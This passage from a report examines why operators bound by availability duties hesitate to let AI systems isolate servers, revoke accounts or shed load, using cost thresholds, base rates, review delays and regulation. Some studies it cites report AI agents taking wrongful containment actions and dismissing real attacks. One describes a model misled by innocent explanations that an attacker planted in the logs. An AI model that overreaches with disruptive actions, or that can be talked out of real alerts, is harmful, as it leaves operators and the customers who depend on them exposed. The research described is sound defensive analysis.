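# How availability requirements make operators reluctant to hand control to autonomous AI

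## Uptime duties and disruptive AI actions

An uptime duty is a contractual, legal or professional obligation to keep a service available. Operators of computer networks, power grids and hospitals work under such duties, and their customers, managers and regulators judge them by how well they fulfil those duties. Some of these operators now have AI systems that can protect a service by interrupting part of it. Because such interruptions can conflict with uptime duties, many operators are reluctant to let the AI act by itself.

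Suppose an AI system that monitors a company's network rates it likely that an attacker has taken control of the server that processes orders. The system could disconnect the server immediately, which would shut the attacker out but also stop the orders. Or it could raise an alarm and wait for someone on staff to investigate, which might take twenty minutes. In that time an attacker can copy data, steal passwords and move on to other machines. Disconnecting the server because of a false positive, an alarm about something harmless, would be a wrongful action that stops orders needlessly, while failing to act against a real attacker would be a missed threat.

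Cutting off the server would be a disruptive action, which is a step that stops, disconnects, restarts or restricts a service to prevent a worse harm. When software chooses and carries out such a step without a person approving it first, the step is an autonomous response.

Security software already responds to some attacks autonomously. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file and a legitimate Windows tool then fetched more of the attacker's code. Microsoft's security product, Defender, detected the attack at 09:23:20, selected isolation at 09:25:02, and had the computer off the network by 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds and involved no person. However, Microsoft is reporting its own product's success, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done with another twenty minutes.

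The QNET computer was a workstation, but the example above concerns a server. Automatic isolation was still in preview in May 2026, and according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft aimed it at end-user workstations. The preview excluded servers and domain controllers (the machines that check everybody's logins), according to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*. On critical machines, Microsoft's software blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic, so it would not have fully isolated the order server. Microsoft gives its software less freedom to cut off machines that more people depend on.

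### How much outage a percentage allows

Availability is the share of time in which a service works as its users need it to. Operators usually state it as a percentage, and small differences near 100% greatly change how much downtime is allowed. A target of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours of outages a year, and each additional nine divides that allowance by ten. Google's *Availability Table* gives 52.6 minutes a year for 99.99% and 5.26 minutes for 99.999%.

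Suppose the AI isolates the order server by mistake, nothing else can take over its work, and staff need 30 minutes to notice, check and reconnect it. With a 99.9% uptime target, the mistake uses about 6% of the year's downtime allowance, which is inconvenient but manageable. At 99.99% it uses 57%. At 99.999% it uses 5.7 years' worth, so the operator would have to avoid all other downtime for that long to average out at its target. The yearly allowance at that level is about five minutes, which is less time than most teams need to work out what has happened, so even a prompt correction by hand would come too late to meet the target.

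The measuring period matters too. Over a single month, 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes, and the same half hour takes up about 70% of that.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, defines availability either as uptime divided by total time or as successful requests divided by all requests. Google prefers the second formula because a service that runs in many places at once is nearly always working somewhere. In Google's example, a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

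Suppose that, in that example, twenty servers share the requests equally, requests arrive evenly through the day, and the AI wrongly isolates one server for 30 minutes. If the other nineteen pick up its work, no request fails and availability is unaffected. If they do not, about 2,600 requests fail, ten times the day's allowance. The AI makes the same mistake in both cases, but the effect depends on spare capacity, which an operator can buy.

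An uptime duty attaches consequences to these numbers. For a typical service to business customers, Google might set a quarterly target of 99.9%, write penalties for missing it into the contract, and hold its own engineers to a stricter internal figure, which creates slack. A service that promises 99.9% and normally achieves 99.95% has 4.38 hours a year to spare, enough for eight wrongful isolations of half an hour each. Google's engineers treat a target as a maximum as well as a minimum, since reliability beyond what users need costs money and slows other work. An operator could therefore count a protective AI's occasional mistakes against the allowance, like any other fault. An operator with a 99.999% duty has no such room. Reluctance should therefore vary widely between services, and a blanket refusal to let software act is hard to justify by arithmetic alone.

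Waiting to act can also use up the downtime allowance, because an outage counts the same whether an attacker or the AI causes it. If ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) takes a service down for one day, it uses 2.7 years of allowance at 99.9% availability and about 274 years at 99.999%. Operators with strict uptime duties have the most to lose from both wrongful actions and missed threats.

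### The actions at issue

Disruptive actions look quite different from one sector to another.

| Action | Where | Harm it should prevent | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Company networks | An attacker reaches other machines | Users lose whatever runs on that computer |
| Revoking an account | Company networks, cloud services | An attacker uses a stolen password | The rightful owner cannot work, and automated jobs under that account fail |
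| Rerouting traffic | Telecom networks | Hostile traffic or a failing link takes down a route | Congestion and dropped connections on the new route |
| Opening a circuit | Power grids, industrial plants | An electrical fault destroys equipment or injures people | Everything that only this circuit feeds loses power |
| Shedding load (disconnecting some customers on purpose) | Power grids | A shortage of supply grows into a general blackout | The chosen customers lose power for no reason |
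| Quarantining a medical device | Hospitals | An infected device spreads malicious software or malfunctions | Clinicians lose the device's readings or its link to patient records |

The first two are forms of containment, which means cutting a suspect device, account or program off from the rest of a system. Actions within a single row can vary in severity. Microsoft distinguishes disabling a user's account, which locks the person out of everything that depends on it, from containing the user, which leaves the account active and blocks its use only on the devices that Defender protects. Shedding load is unusual because it imposes a smaller outage on chosen customers to spare the rest, so somebody loses service even when the software is right.

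### Degrees of authority

An operator can give software four degrees of authority over any of these actions. With advice only, the software reports or recommends and a person does the rest. Monitor mode, in which a protective tool reports threats but does not block them, is an example. Under human approval, the software proposes an action and a person must accept it before it happens. At the third degree, the software acts unless a person stops it. At the fourth, it acts and people find out afterwards.

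Actions that a person can stop and actions with no person involved both count as autonomous responses, because nobody approves them beforehand. In practice the two can differ little. In the QNET case, 26 seconds passed between Defender's decision and the completed isolation, so a staff member authorized to intervene would have needed to be looking at the right screen. Staff could release the computer later, and the isolation would have expired after a set time anyway, but neither gave them a real chance to prevent it.

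The degree of autonomy is often a setting. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* documents an automation that isolates a computer when Defender reports a severe infection. The administrator chooses whether the isolation runs automatically or only after approval, and the detection and action are the same in both cases.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide control between humans and AI in power grids, railways and air traffic. Humans can keep full control with AI assistance, humans and AI can make decisions jointly and both be able to act, or AI can have full control, with humans intervening when something fails. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, is an example of the first. It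 offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose and carry out the action themselves. The paper recommends giving AI more control only after the tool has shown that it is reliable, robust and explainable.

### Rules, detectors and agents

Much of operators' experience with automated shutdowns comes from software that nobody would call AI today. Three kinds of software need to be distinguished, as they are in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

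Fixed rules are conditions a person wrote down, such as "if the current exceeds this value, open the circuit." The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do.

A learned detector is a program that estimates how likely a new case is to be an attack or a fault, using criteria learned from past cases rather than written by a person. Its makers can measure its error rate on data that resembles those cases, but they know much less about how it will behave on data that does not.

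A language-model agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, with other software as tools. It may combine steps in ways nobody listed in advance, so Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of official advice on such agents, recommends that organisations increase an agent's access and autonomy gradually and impose "do-not-do" rules that the agent cannot override.

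Real products combine learned detection with fixed responses. Defender's detection uses neural networks, decision trees and small language models, but it can only take actions from a short, fixed list. Check Point's automation is a fixed rule triggered by an alarm from Defender, so the rule can work correctly and still act on a mistake by the learned detector.

Evidence about fixed rules applies only partly to AI. It does show the harm a wrongful action can cause, because a customer whose service stops loses the same amount whichever kind of software stopped it. But AI is less predictable than a fixed rule, so an operator's good record with a simple rule is weak evidence that a learned detector will act correctly, and even weaker evidence about an agent that can improvise.

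### Why a power plant ranks its risks differently from an office

Security staff usually work towards three aims: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability. In office computing, they typically rank these in that order. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead puts safety first for operational technology, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switchgear.

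The reason is that these computers control physical processes, many of which run continuously. A leaked pump reading rarely hurts anyone, but stopping the computer disturbs the process, and even a momentary interruption may be unacceptable. Operators therefore schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test every change exhaustively first. When an office server restarts, people wait and then carry on, and NIST accepts rebooting as a normal response in such systems.

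Safety ranks above availability in this order, which rules out some shutoffs by an AI and requires others. "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable," according to NIST. This excludes some actions that would seem routine in an office. For example, revoking a control-room operator's account during an emergency leaves the turbine spinning and removes the person who could slow it down. But if pressure in a boiler exceeds its limit, shutting down is the safe course and availability has to give way. Plant operators will accept a stop, but they want it to be one they have planned for.

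Confidentiality can justify an outage in an office-type service. Google's chapter gives the example of an application that begins to show one user's private contacts to another. Google considers it appropriate in that case to take the whole service down while engineers fix the fault, even though the chapter comes from people whose job is to keep services up. A water utility seems unlikely to stop its pumps because contact details were exposed.

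The division is rough. Telecom networks and payment systems run on fairly ordinary computers but have uptime duties closer to a power plant's. Hospitals have both kinds of system, sometimes on the same network. Operational technology has also adopted office hardware and network protocols, as NIST notes, so containment on the office side can affect the plant. Plant equipment stays in use for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and often lacks the memory or computing power to run security software. The surrounding network then has to protect it, for instance with a firewall that inspects and blocks traffic, and blocking traffic to a controller is itself a disruptive action.

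### The price of waiting

Waiting for a person to act does more harm than it used to. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers are using language-model agents to automate stages of their intrusions. By November 2026 the agency had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers' techniques are familiar, but they can now move faster and target more organisations. Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agency was also urging "advance authorization", which presumably means deciding before an attack who or what may disconnect a system.

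An operator who limits an AI to giving advice in these conditions may be making a sound decision, because wrongful actions are expensive and in some places dangerous. But the operator may also be avoiding small outages of its own making and accepting a larger one caused by an attacker. Whether the limit is sound depends on how often the alarms are false, how much harm a wrongful action does, and how much damage an attack or fault does before a person responds.

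## How sure an AI must be before it acts

Suppose again that an AI has raised an alarm about the server that processes orders and can either disconnect the server or leave it running. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let D be what the company loses, in orders and staff time, if the AI disconnects a healthy server. Let L be the loss that disconnecting the server would prevent if the attack is real. L leaves out anything the attacker has already stolen or broken, because disconnecting the server won't bring it back.

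Disconnecting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)D on average. Leaving the server running costs pL on average. Disconnecting is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p > D / (D + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. If D and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed attack costs nineteen times as much as a needless outage, the threshold is 5%, and the AI should sometimes disconnect a server that is probably healthy.

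This derivation counts D only when the alarm is false, but orders also stop when the alarm is right. If the company pays D either way, the threshold becomes p > D/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probability estimates, applies this version to whether a person should check an AI's answer. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a check is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%. Under this version, acting is never worthwhile if D is as large as L, however sure the AI is. The two formulas give almost the same result when D is small compared with L, and they agree exactly if the L in the first formula already has D subtracted from it.

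An uptime requirement raises the harm from an unstopped attack as well as the harm from disconnecting a server, because ransomware causes outages too. If an operator counts only downtime and weighs a half-hour disconnection against a day lost to ransomware, disconnecting is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds about 2%, so quite thin evidence would be enough. But if the attacker only wants to copy data, the service stays up and the attack causes no downtime, so by the same measure the operator should never disconnect the server. Judging operators by uptime therefore discourages them more from stopping data theft than from stopping ransomware.

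### Putting a price on a response

The idea of weighing a response against the damage it prevents is more than twenty years old in computer security. Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, scored the damage from an attack by multiplying a score for the type of attack by one for the importance of the target. The attack score is 100 for gaining full control of a machine, 30 for making a service unusable (a denial-of-service attack) and 2 for probing for information. The target score is 5 for a firewall, 4 for a mail or web server and 2 for a Unix workstation. A denial-of-service attack therefore scores 150 against a firewall and 60 against a workstation.

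Responses are also scored by the burden they impose, and the system responds only if the attack's damage would exceed that burden. It only logs a simple probe, because the base damage is 2 and the base burden of a response is 5. Lee and colleagues include a penalty for blocking a legitimate user, and suggest scoring it like a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, since the user loses access in both cases.

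Their rule for responding assumes that the alarm is correct, so it leaves out p, the probability that it is. Adding p to their scores shows how high it must be to justify a response. For a remote attack that gains full control, the base scores are 100 for damage, 60 for the response and 30 for the penalty. If the response score counts whether or not the alarm is correct, the threshold for p is (60 + 30) / (100 + 30), or about 69%. The threshold is the same for a firewall as for a workstation, because the machine's importance multiplies all three scores and cancels out.

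Disconnecting a more important machine does more harm (D), but so does losing it to an attacker (L), so importance alone cannot explain why Microsoft kept servers out of its automatic isolation. The exclusion makes sense if D grows faster than L, perhaps because hundreds of other programs stop when a server does, or if the detector makes more mistakes on servers.

### Why most alarms can be false

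The probability p depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, meaning how common attacks are among everything the detector examines. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the few who are sick.

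Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that records a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten entries, so only one entry in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that catches every intrusion must flag no more than about one harmless entry in 100,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. The false positive rate matters much more. If the installation groups its entries into 100,000 events and accepts 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms are right, and Axelsson expects that people would no longer care when the alarm goes off.

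Suppose a company has 100,000 login sessions a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. If an AI automatically blocked every flagged session, it would block about 10 attacks and 100 harmless sessions a day, so about 9% of the blocked sessions would be attacks.

Suppose also that stopping an attack saves $500,000. If wrongly cutting off a session costs $20,000, the threshold is about 4%, and acting on every alarm saves money overall. The company loses about $2 million a day to wrongful actions but prevents almost $5 million of damage. If a wrongful action costs $300,000 instead, the threshold rises to 37.5%, and acting on every alarm from the same detector would lose the company $30 million a day to prevent the same damage.

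The company would have to cut its false alarms from 100 a day to about 16 to justify automatic action at the higher price. Catching the 1% of attacks it misses would barely help.

Published test scores can hide this problem. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) reports that 99.7% of its system's alarms were right on a set of network traffic from internet-connected devices. The system caught 96.1% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier system tested. Those figures are consistent only if attacks made up roughly 86% of the test cases. In the company above, the same error rates would produce about 1,800 false alarms a day and fewer than 10 true ones, so an alarm would be right about 0.5% of the time. Automatic action would cost more than it saved even if each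 mistake cost only $20,000.

### Asking a person first

The options considered so far are to act or do nothing, but an AI can also wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting, because acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The most familiar way to wait is to ask a person before acting.

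Asking has two costs. One is the cost of the review itself, r. The other is the extra damage that a real attacker does during the delay, l(t), where t is the time before the person responds. If the reviewer is always right, asking costs p·l(t) + r on average. The AI should act at once when

(1 − p)D < p·l(t) + r

and otherwise it should ask, provided that asking is also cheaper than ignoring the alarm. Suppose that a review costs $50 in the company above. The average costs per alarm are then as follows.

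| Response to one alarm | If a wrongful action costs $20,000 | If a wrongful action costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Act at once | $18,200 | $273,000 |
| Ask, with $100,000 of damage during the delay if the attack is real | $9,100 | $9,100 |
| Ask, with $400,000 of damage during the delay if the attack is real | $36,100 | $36,100 |
| Ask, with $100,000 of damage during the delay, and the reviewer is wrong one time in five | $19,900 | $70,900 |

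With a slow attacker, asking a person first is the best choice at either price. When a mistake costs $20,000, acting at once is better than doing nothing but twice as expensive as asking. With a fast attacker, acting at once becomes the best choice if a mistake costs $20,000, while asking remains best for the more expensive mistake. At $20,000 per mistake, the confidence the AI needs to act alone falls from about 17% to about 5% as the damage during the delay rises from $100,000 to $400,000. The faster attacks that CISA describes therefore strengthen the case for autonomous response, but mostly where mistakes are cheap.

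The delay t has to include the time a person takes to decide. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that takes a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning sign to a recommendation on an analyst's screen. That figure excludes the analyst's decision, which could take far longer. The system quarantines a mailbox automatically after a second AI has checked the reasoning, but it needs human approval to disconnect a computer. That fits the formula if wrongly quarantining a mailbox does much less harm than wrongly disconnecting a computer. The paper also lists the consequences of false positives among the five concerns that security chiefs consistently raise before they authorise an autonomous agent.

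An operator also cannot count on a person being available. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) models an agent whose human is free only some of the time. If the person is free in one period out of ten, the agent waits ten periods on average, and losses from the delay grow. The best policy in that model is for the agent to keep searching for the answer after it has asked, as long as the search is expected to prevent more loss than it adds. A security AI could likewise keep collecting evidence while its alarm waits in a queue, and might become sure enough to act, or to withdraw the alarm, before anyone reads it.

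When reviewers are busy, each review also takes up time needed for others. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people who check drafts written by AI, finds that a longer queue makes it optimal to check fewer drafts and to spend less effort on each check. At twenty minutes each, the company's 110 alarms a day would take almost 37 hours to review, so the company would need about five full-time analysts, or its reviewers would have to hurry.

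Hurried reviewers make mistakes, and the last row of the table shows how much that matters. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, whether or not the attack is real, asking costs

r + p[(1 − e)l(t) + eL] + (1 − p)eD

because the reviewer now dismisses some real attacks and approves some wrongful actions. With e at 20%, asking is no longer the best choice at either price. Acting at once is slightly cheaper when a mistake costs $20,000, and ignoring the alarm is cheaper when it costs $300,000. Human approval is often treated as the safe option, but an unreliable reviewer can make it worse than having no reviewer.

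Work outside security reaches the same conclusion. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check what software has read from a document. If 5% of items are still wrong after review, and a check costs 1% of the loss from an error, checking is worthwhile only when the software's confidence is below 94%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, calculates a break-even reviewer accuracy of about 93% and finds it to be between 90% and 95% in experiments.

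The AI's own accuracy also matters. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) considers a robot that has to repair a fault and can ask a person whose answer is right 80% of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, and go ahead without asking if its diagnosis is right 80% of the time. If the drawbacks of asking are large enough, the robot should never ask.

### A test of automatic containment

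*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured both false alarms and delay in a simulated company. The simulation follows Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure but uses none of Google's internal data. The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real incident.

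Canale assumed that analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day and compared how many attacks different methods found.

| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Unusual sequences of events | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Rules tuned to ignore routine activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
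| Tuned evidence added up for each person or machine | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with evidence shared between linked people and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The fixed patterns found the most attacks but would have been useless to the analysts. Combining weak evidence worked much better, though it depended on conditions a real company may not have. With ten times the people and traffic, one of the combined methods found only half as many attacks within the same limit. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source, Canale's methods found the planted attackers within the limit only once.

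Adding a language model to read the alerts removed about 90% of the false positives, but the model also dismissed real attacks. In one two-day simulation, the earlier stages detected 39 of 73 attacks, and the model then dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of those 39, depending on which Gemini model Canale used. An attacker who could plant plausible innocent explanations in the logs and try again made the weaker model dismiss more than half of the attacks it had previously kept.

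Canale got better results by restricting which alerts the model could dismiss. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it was at least 90% confident. In three simulations with Gemini 4, this arrangement found 61% of attacks and lost none that had been detected, with 5.8 false positives a day compared with 17.8 without the model. In three new simulations, it found 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed four of the 23 that depended on its verdict. The arrangement was much weaker against unfamiliar attacks, finding 17% of them in the first three simulations, compared with 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules.

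The containment test used the two-day simulation with 73 attacks, without the restrictive policy. In one version, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that depended on working hours. In another, the software immediately isolated the suspect person or machine if the model classified the activity as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model classified as benign and passed the rest to a person.

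| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

Automation was about three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. It contained fewer mainly because the model could dismiss alerts as well as act on them, and an attack it dismissed never reached a person. The medians also describe different sets of attacks, so they do not show how much faster automation was on any given attack. Canale specifies a delay for the human reviewers but no error rate, which probably makes them look better than they would be in practice.

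Canale scored the test over a day and a half. In that time the software took about three wrongful actions and left fifteen more attacks uncontained than the human reviewers did. Leaving aside analysts' time, the missed attacks did more harm unless a wrongful action is more than five times as harmful as an uncontained attack. In this test, the software's power to close alerts did more harm than its power to disconnect systems, which is what an operator worried about automation would normally want to restrict. Software that could isolate a machine at high confidence but had to leave every other alert to a person might keep much of the speed without missing the attacks, though Canale did not test that version.

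Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the automatic actions to 14 a day and the wrongful ones to 1.3. The wrongful share fell from about 12% to 9%, but the software also took roughly one fewer correct action a day. The stricter setting passes such cases to a person, so the correct action is only delayed, as long as the person makes the right decision. Canale does not report how many attacks were contained at this setting.

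The share of wrongful actions would be far higher in most real companies, because attacks there are much rarer than in this simulation, which had about 49 a day among 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and wrongful actions stayed at two a day, the software would take about one correct action and fourteen wrongful ones a week. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little.

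### When the numbers are wrong

The threshold is only useful if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Canale's specially trained models reported 90% confidence in every answer, because their training examples had always contained that figure. A threshold of 80% would therefore let every verdict through, and one of 95% would let none through. The general-purpose Gemini models' confidence varied more but was not very informative. They scored 0.25 and 0.18 on a standard measure of error, where lower is better and always reporting 50% confidence scores 0.25.

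Training can also create an action threshold that nobody chose. Canale trained a small model by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for dismissing a false alarm and 0 for passing it to a person. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for dismissing it and 0.5 for passing it on. Under these rewards, dismissing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%, a very lax standard for ignoring a possible intrusion. The trained models dismissed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36% before this training. Canale suggests that the reward is the likely cause but could not confirm it. A much larger penalty for dismissing attacks had mixed effects.

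Agents may also act too readily even when they understand the attack. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of how language-model agents respond to security incidents, GPT-5.2 identified the real threat but took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of 40 episodes. It looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. The instructions may have encouraged the model to use the containment tools by listing every one with examples, but operators of real deployments also tell agents what tools they have.

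An estimate can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in particular circumstances. *SecODD* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that sees a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of a migration the company had approved, but nobody had given the agent the schedule. *SecODD* proposes withdrawing the agent's authority when such information is missing and requiring two independent signs of ransomware. Attackers can also cause errors by deliberately provoking false alarms.

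L is even harder to know than p, because it depends on what an attacker would have done if nobody had acted. Lee and colleagues warn that trying to quantify every cost usually gives misleading results, and they recommend comparing rough magnitudes. *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response* (Debar, 2015) presents a later index that divides the net benefit of a response by its costs, including collateral damage. Debar also notes that the impacts are difficult to estimate in absolute terms.

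An operator can sometimes decide whether to act without exact cost estimates. Acting is worthwhile when L/D, the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a wrongful action, is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of alarms that are right. If 9% of alarms are right, the operator only has to judge whether a missed attack would cost more than about ten times as much as a wrongful action. The answer is often obvious for an office laptop, but it may not be for a payment system, where both costs could run to millions and a small change in either estimate could reverse the decision.

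Finally, the formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. If an operator pays for the outages it causes but its customers bear most of the loss from stolen data, the threshold that minimizes the operator's costs will be higher than the one that minimizes total costs.

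## Who pays and who is blamed for an outage

An operator rarely bears the whole cost of a wrongful action (D) or a missed threat (L). Suppose a retailer's AI raises an alarm about the order server, and the losses would be divided as follows.

| | Retailer | Customers and other firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful disconnection (D) | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Missed threat (L) | $140,000 | $760,000 | $900,000 |

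If everyone's losses count, shutting down the server is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being right ($100,000 / $1,000,000). If only the retailer's losses count, the chance must exceed 30% ($60,000 / $200,000). When the chance is 20%, leaving the server running saves the retailer $20,000 but increases total losses by $100,000, on average.

More generally, an operator that bears a share a of D and a share b of L has a threshold of aD / (aD + bL). This equals society's threshold when a and b are equal, even if both are tiny. The retailer is too cautious because it bears 60% of D and only about 16% of L. An operator that bears a larger share of L than of D would be too eager. For example, a cloud company that cut off a customer's server to protect its own network, and bore 5% of D and half of L, would have a threshold of about 1%.

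Penalties change these shares. If the retailer expected to pay a further $400,000 for a missed threat, its threshold would fall to 10%, the same as society's. If penalties for outages doubled its share of D to $120,000, its threshold would rise to 46%.

### What contracts and regulators penalise

Cloud contracts usually compensate customers for an outage with a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. In its standard terms for EC2 rented servers, Amazon promises 99.99% availability across a region each month. It credits 10% of the monthly charge if availability falls below that level, 30% below 99% and 100% below 95%. A customer that pays $10,000 a month and loses the service for five hours gets $1,000, regardless of how many orders it missed. The customer gets no credit if an attacker copies its data but leaves the service running. The credits are so small that a cloud company probably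 worries more about losing customers.

Grid operators face much larger penalties. In the United States, regulators can fine them more than $1 million per violation per day for breaking the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, which spread because an engineer had switched off the protection that should have isolated a fault. NERC's standards also cover computer security, and in 2019 it fined an unnamed utility $10 million for 127 violations of those rules. Another standard requires utilities to investigate protective equipment both when it trips unnecessarily and when it fails to trip, so operators have reason to avoid both mistakes. But the fines are for breaching the standards, so a utility that followed them could suffer an outage or an attack without being fined.

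Telecom firms must also keep emergency calls working. The British regulator Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after a fault stopped nearly 14,000 emergency call attempts, and Optus also faced penalties for emergency calls that failed during its outage in Australia. In the United States, T-Mobile paid $19.5 million to settle an investigation into a 2020 outage that lasted more than twelve hours and in which over 20,000 emergency calls failed. But in 2024 T-Mobile agreed to a $31.5 million settlement over several data breaches, half as a penalty and half to be spent on security. A telecom firm that protected its uptime in a way that let attackers in could therefore end up paying more than it would have for an outage.

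The European Union's 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, requires firms in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure both to manage security risks and to plan for continuity of service. Its definition of an incident includes anything that compromises availability, whether or not an attacker caused it, so a serious wrongful action by a security AI could be reportable in the same way as an attack. For the most important firms, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

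Apart from service credits, these rules penalise both outages and missed attacks. They may still do more to deter outages, because an outage is obvious within minutes and easy to measure. To punish a missed attack, a regulator has to find out about it and then show that the firm's precautions were inadequate, which can take years.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI more strictly when it is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarified the definition in July. An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would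 endanger them.

The Act requires human oversight of such a system. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its decisions and stop it safely. The Act does not require a human to approve each action in critical infrastructure, so an autonomous response can comply if somebody is in a position to intervene. As the QNET case showed, 26 seconds may be too short for a person to intervene effectively.

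Many of the tools discussed so far may escape these requirements anyway. A recital in the original Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) keep that exclusion and require that an AI directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to be covered. An AI that closes a valve when pressure gets too high would therefore be covered. An AI that isolates the valve's controller because it detects a possible intruder probably would not be, though either could cut off the water by mistake.

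The second way of qualifying makes this less certain. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it can include systems that seem unrelated to safety, because only the consequences of a malfunction matter. The July amendments reinforce this point with a separate provision that systems qualify if their failure would endanger health and safety. If wrongly isolating a boiler's controller could injure someone, the provision seems to cover the AI that isolates it, but the recital seems to exclude that AI. The draft guidelines date from May, before the amendments, so they don't settle this.

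The amendments also postponed the rules for AI in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator therefore has a reason to install a system early and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make it safer. Because the rules don't yet apply, the Act can't explain much of operators' present caution, except where they are already preparing to comply.

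### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

People often judge harm caused by an action more harshly than the same harm caused by inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill the child, and participants gave the highest risk of this that they would accept. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any risk below 10 in 10,000. Most gave an answer well below 9, and the reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, as if a death from the vaccine were twice as bad as a death from flu.

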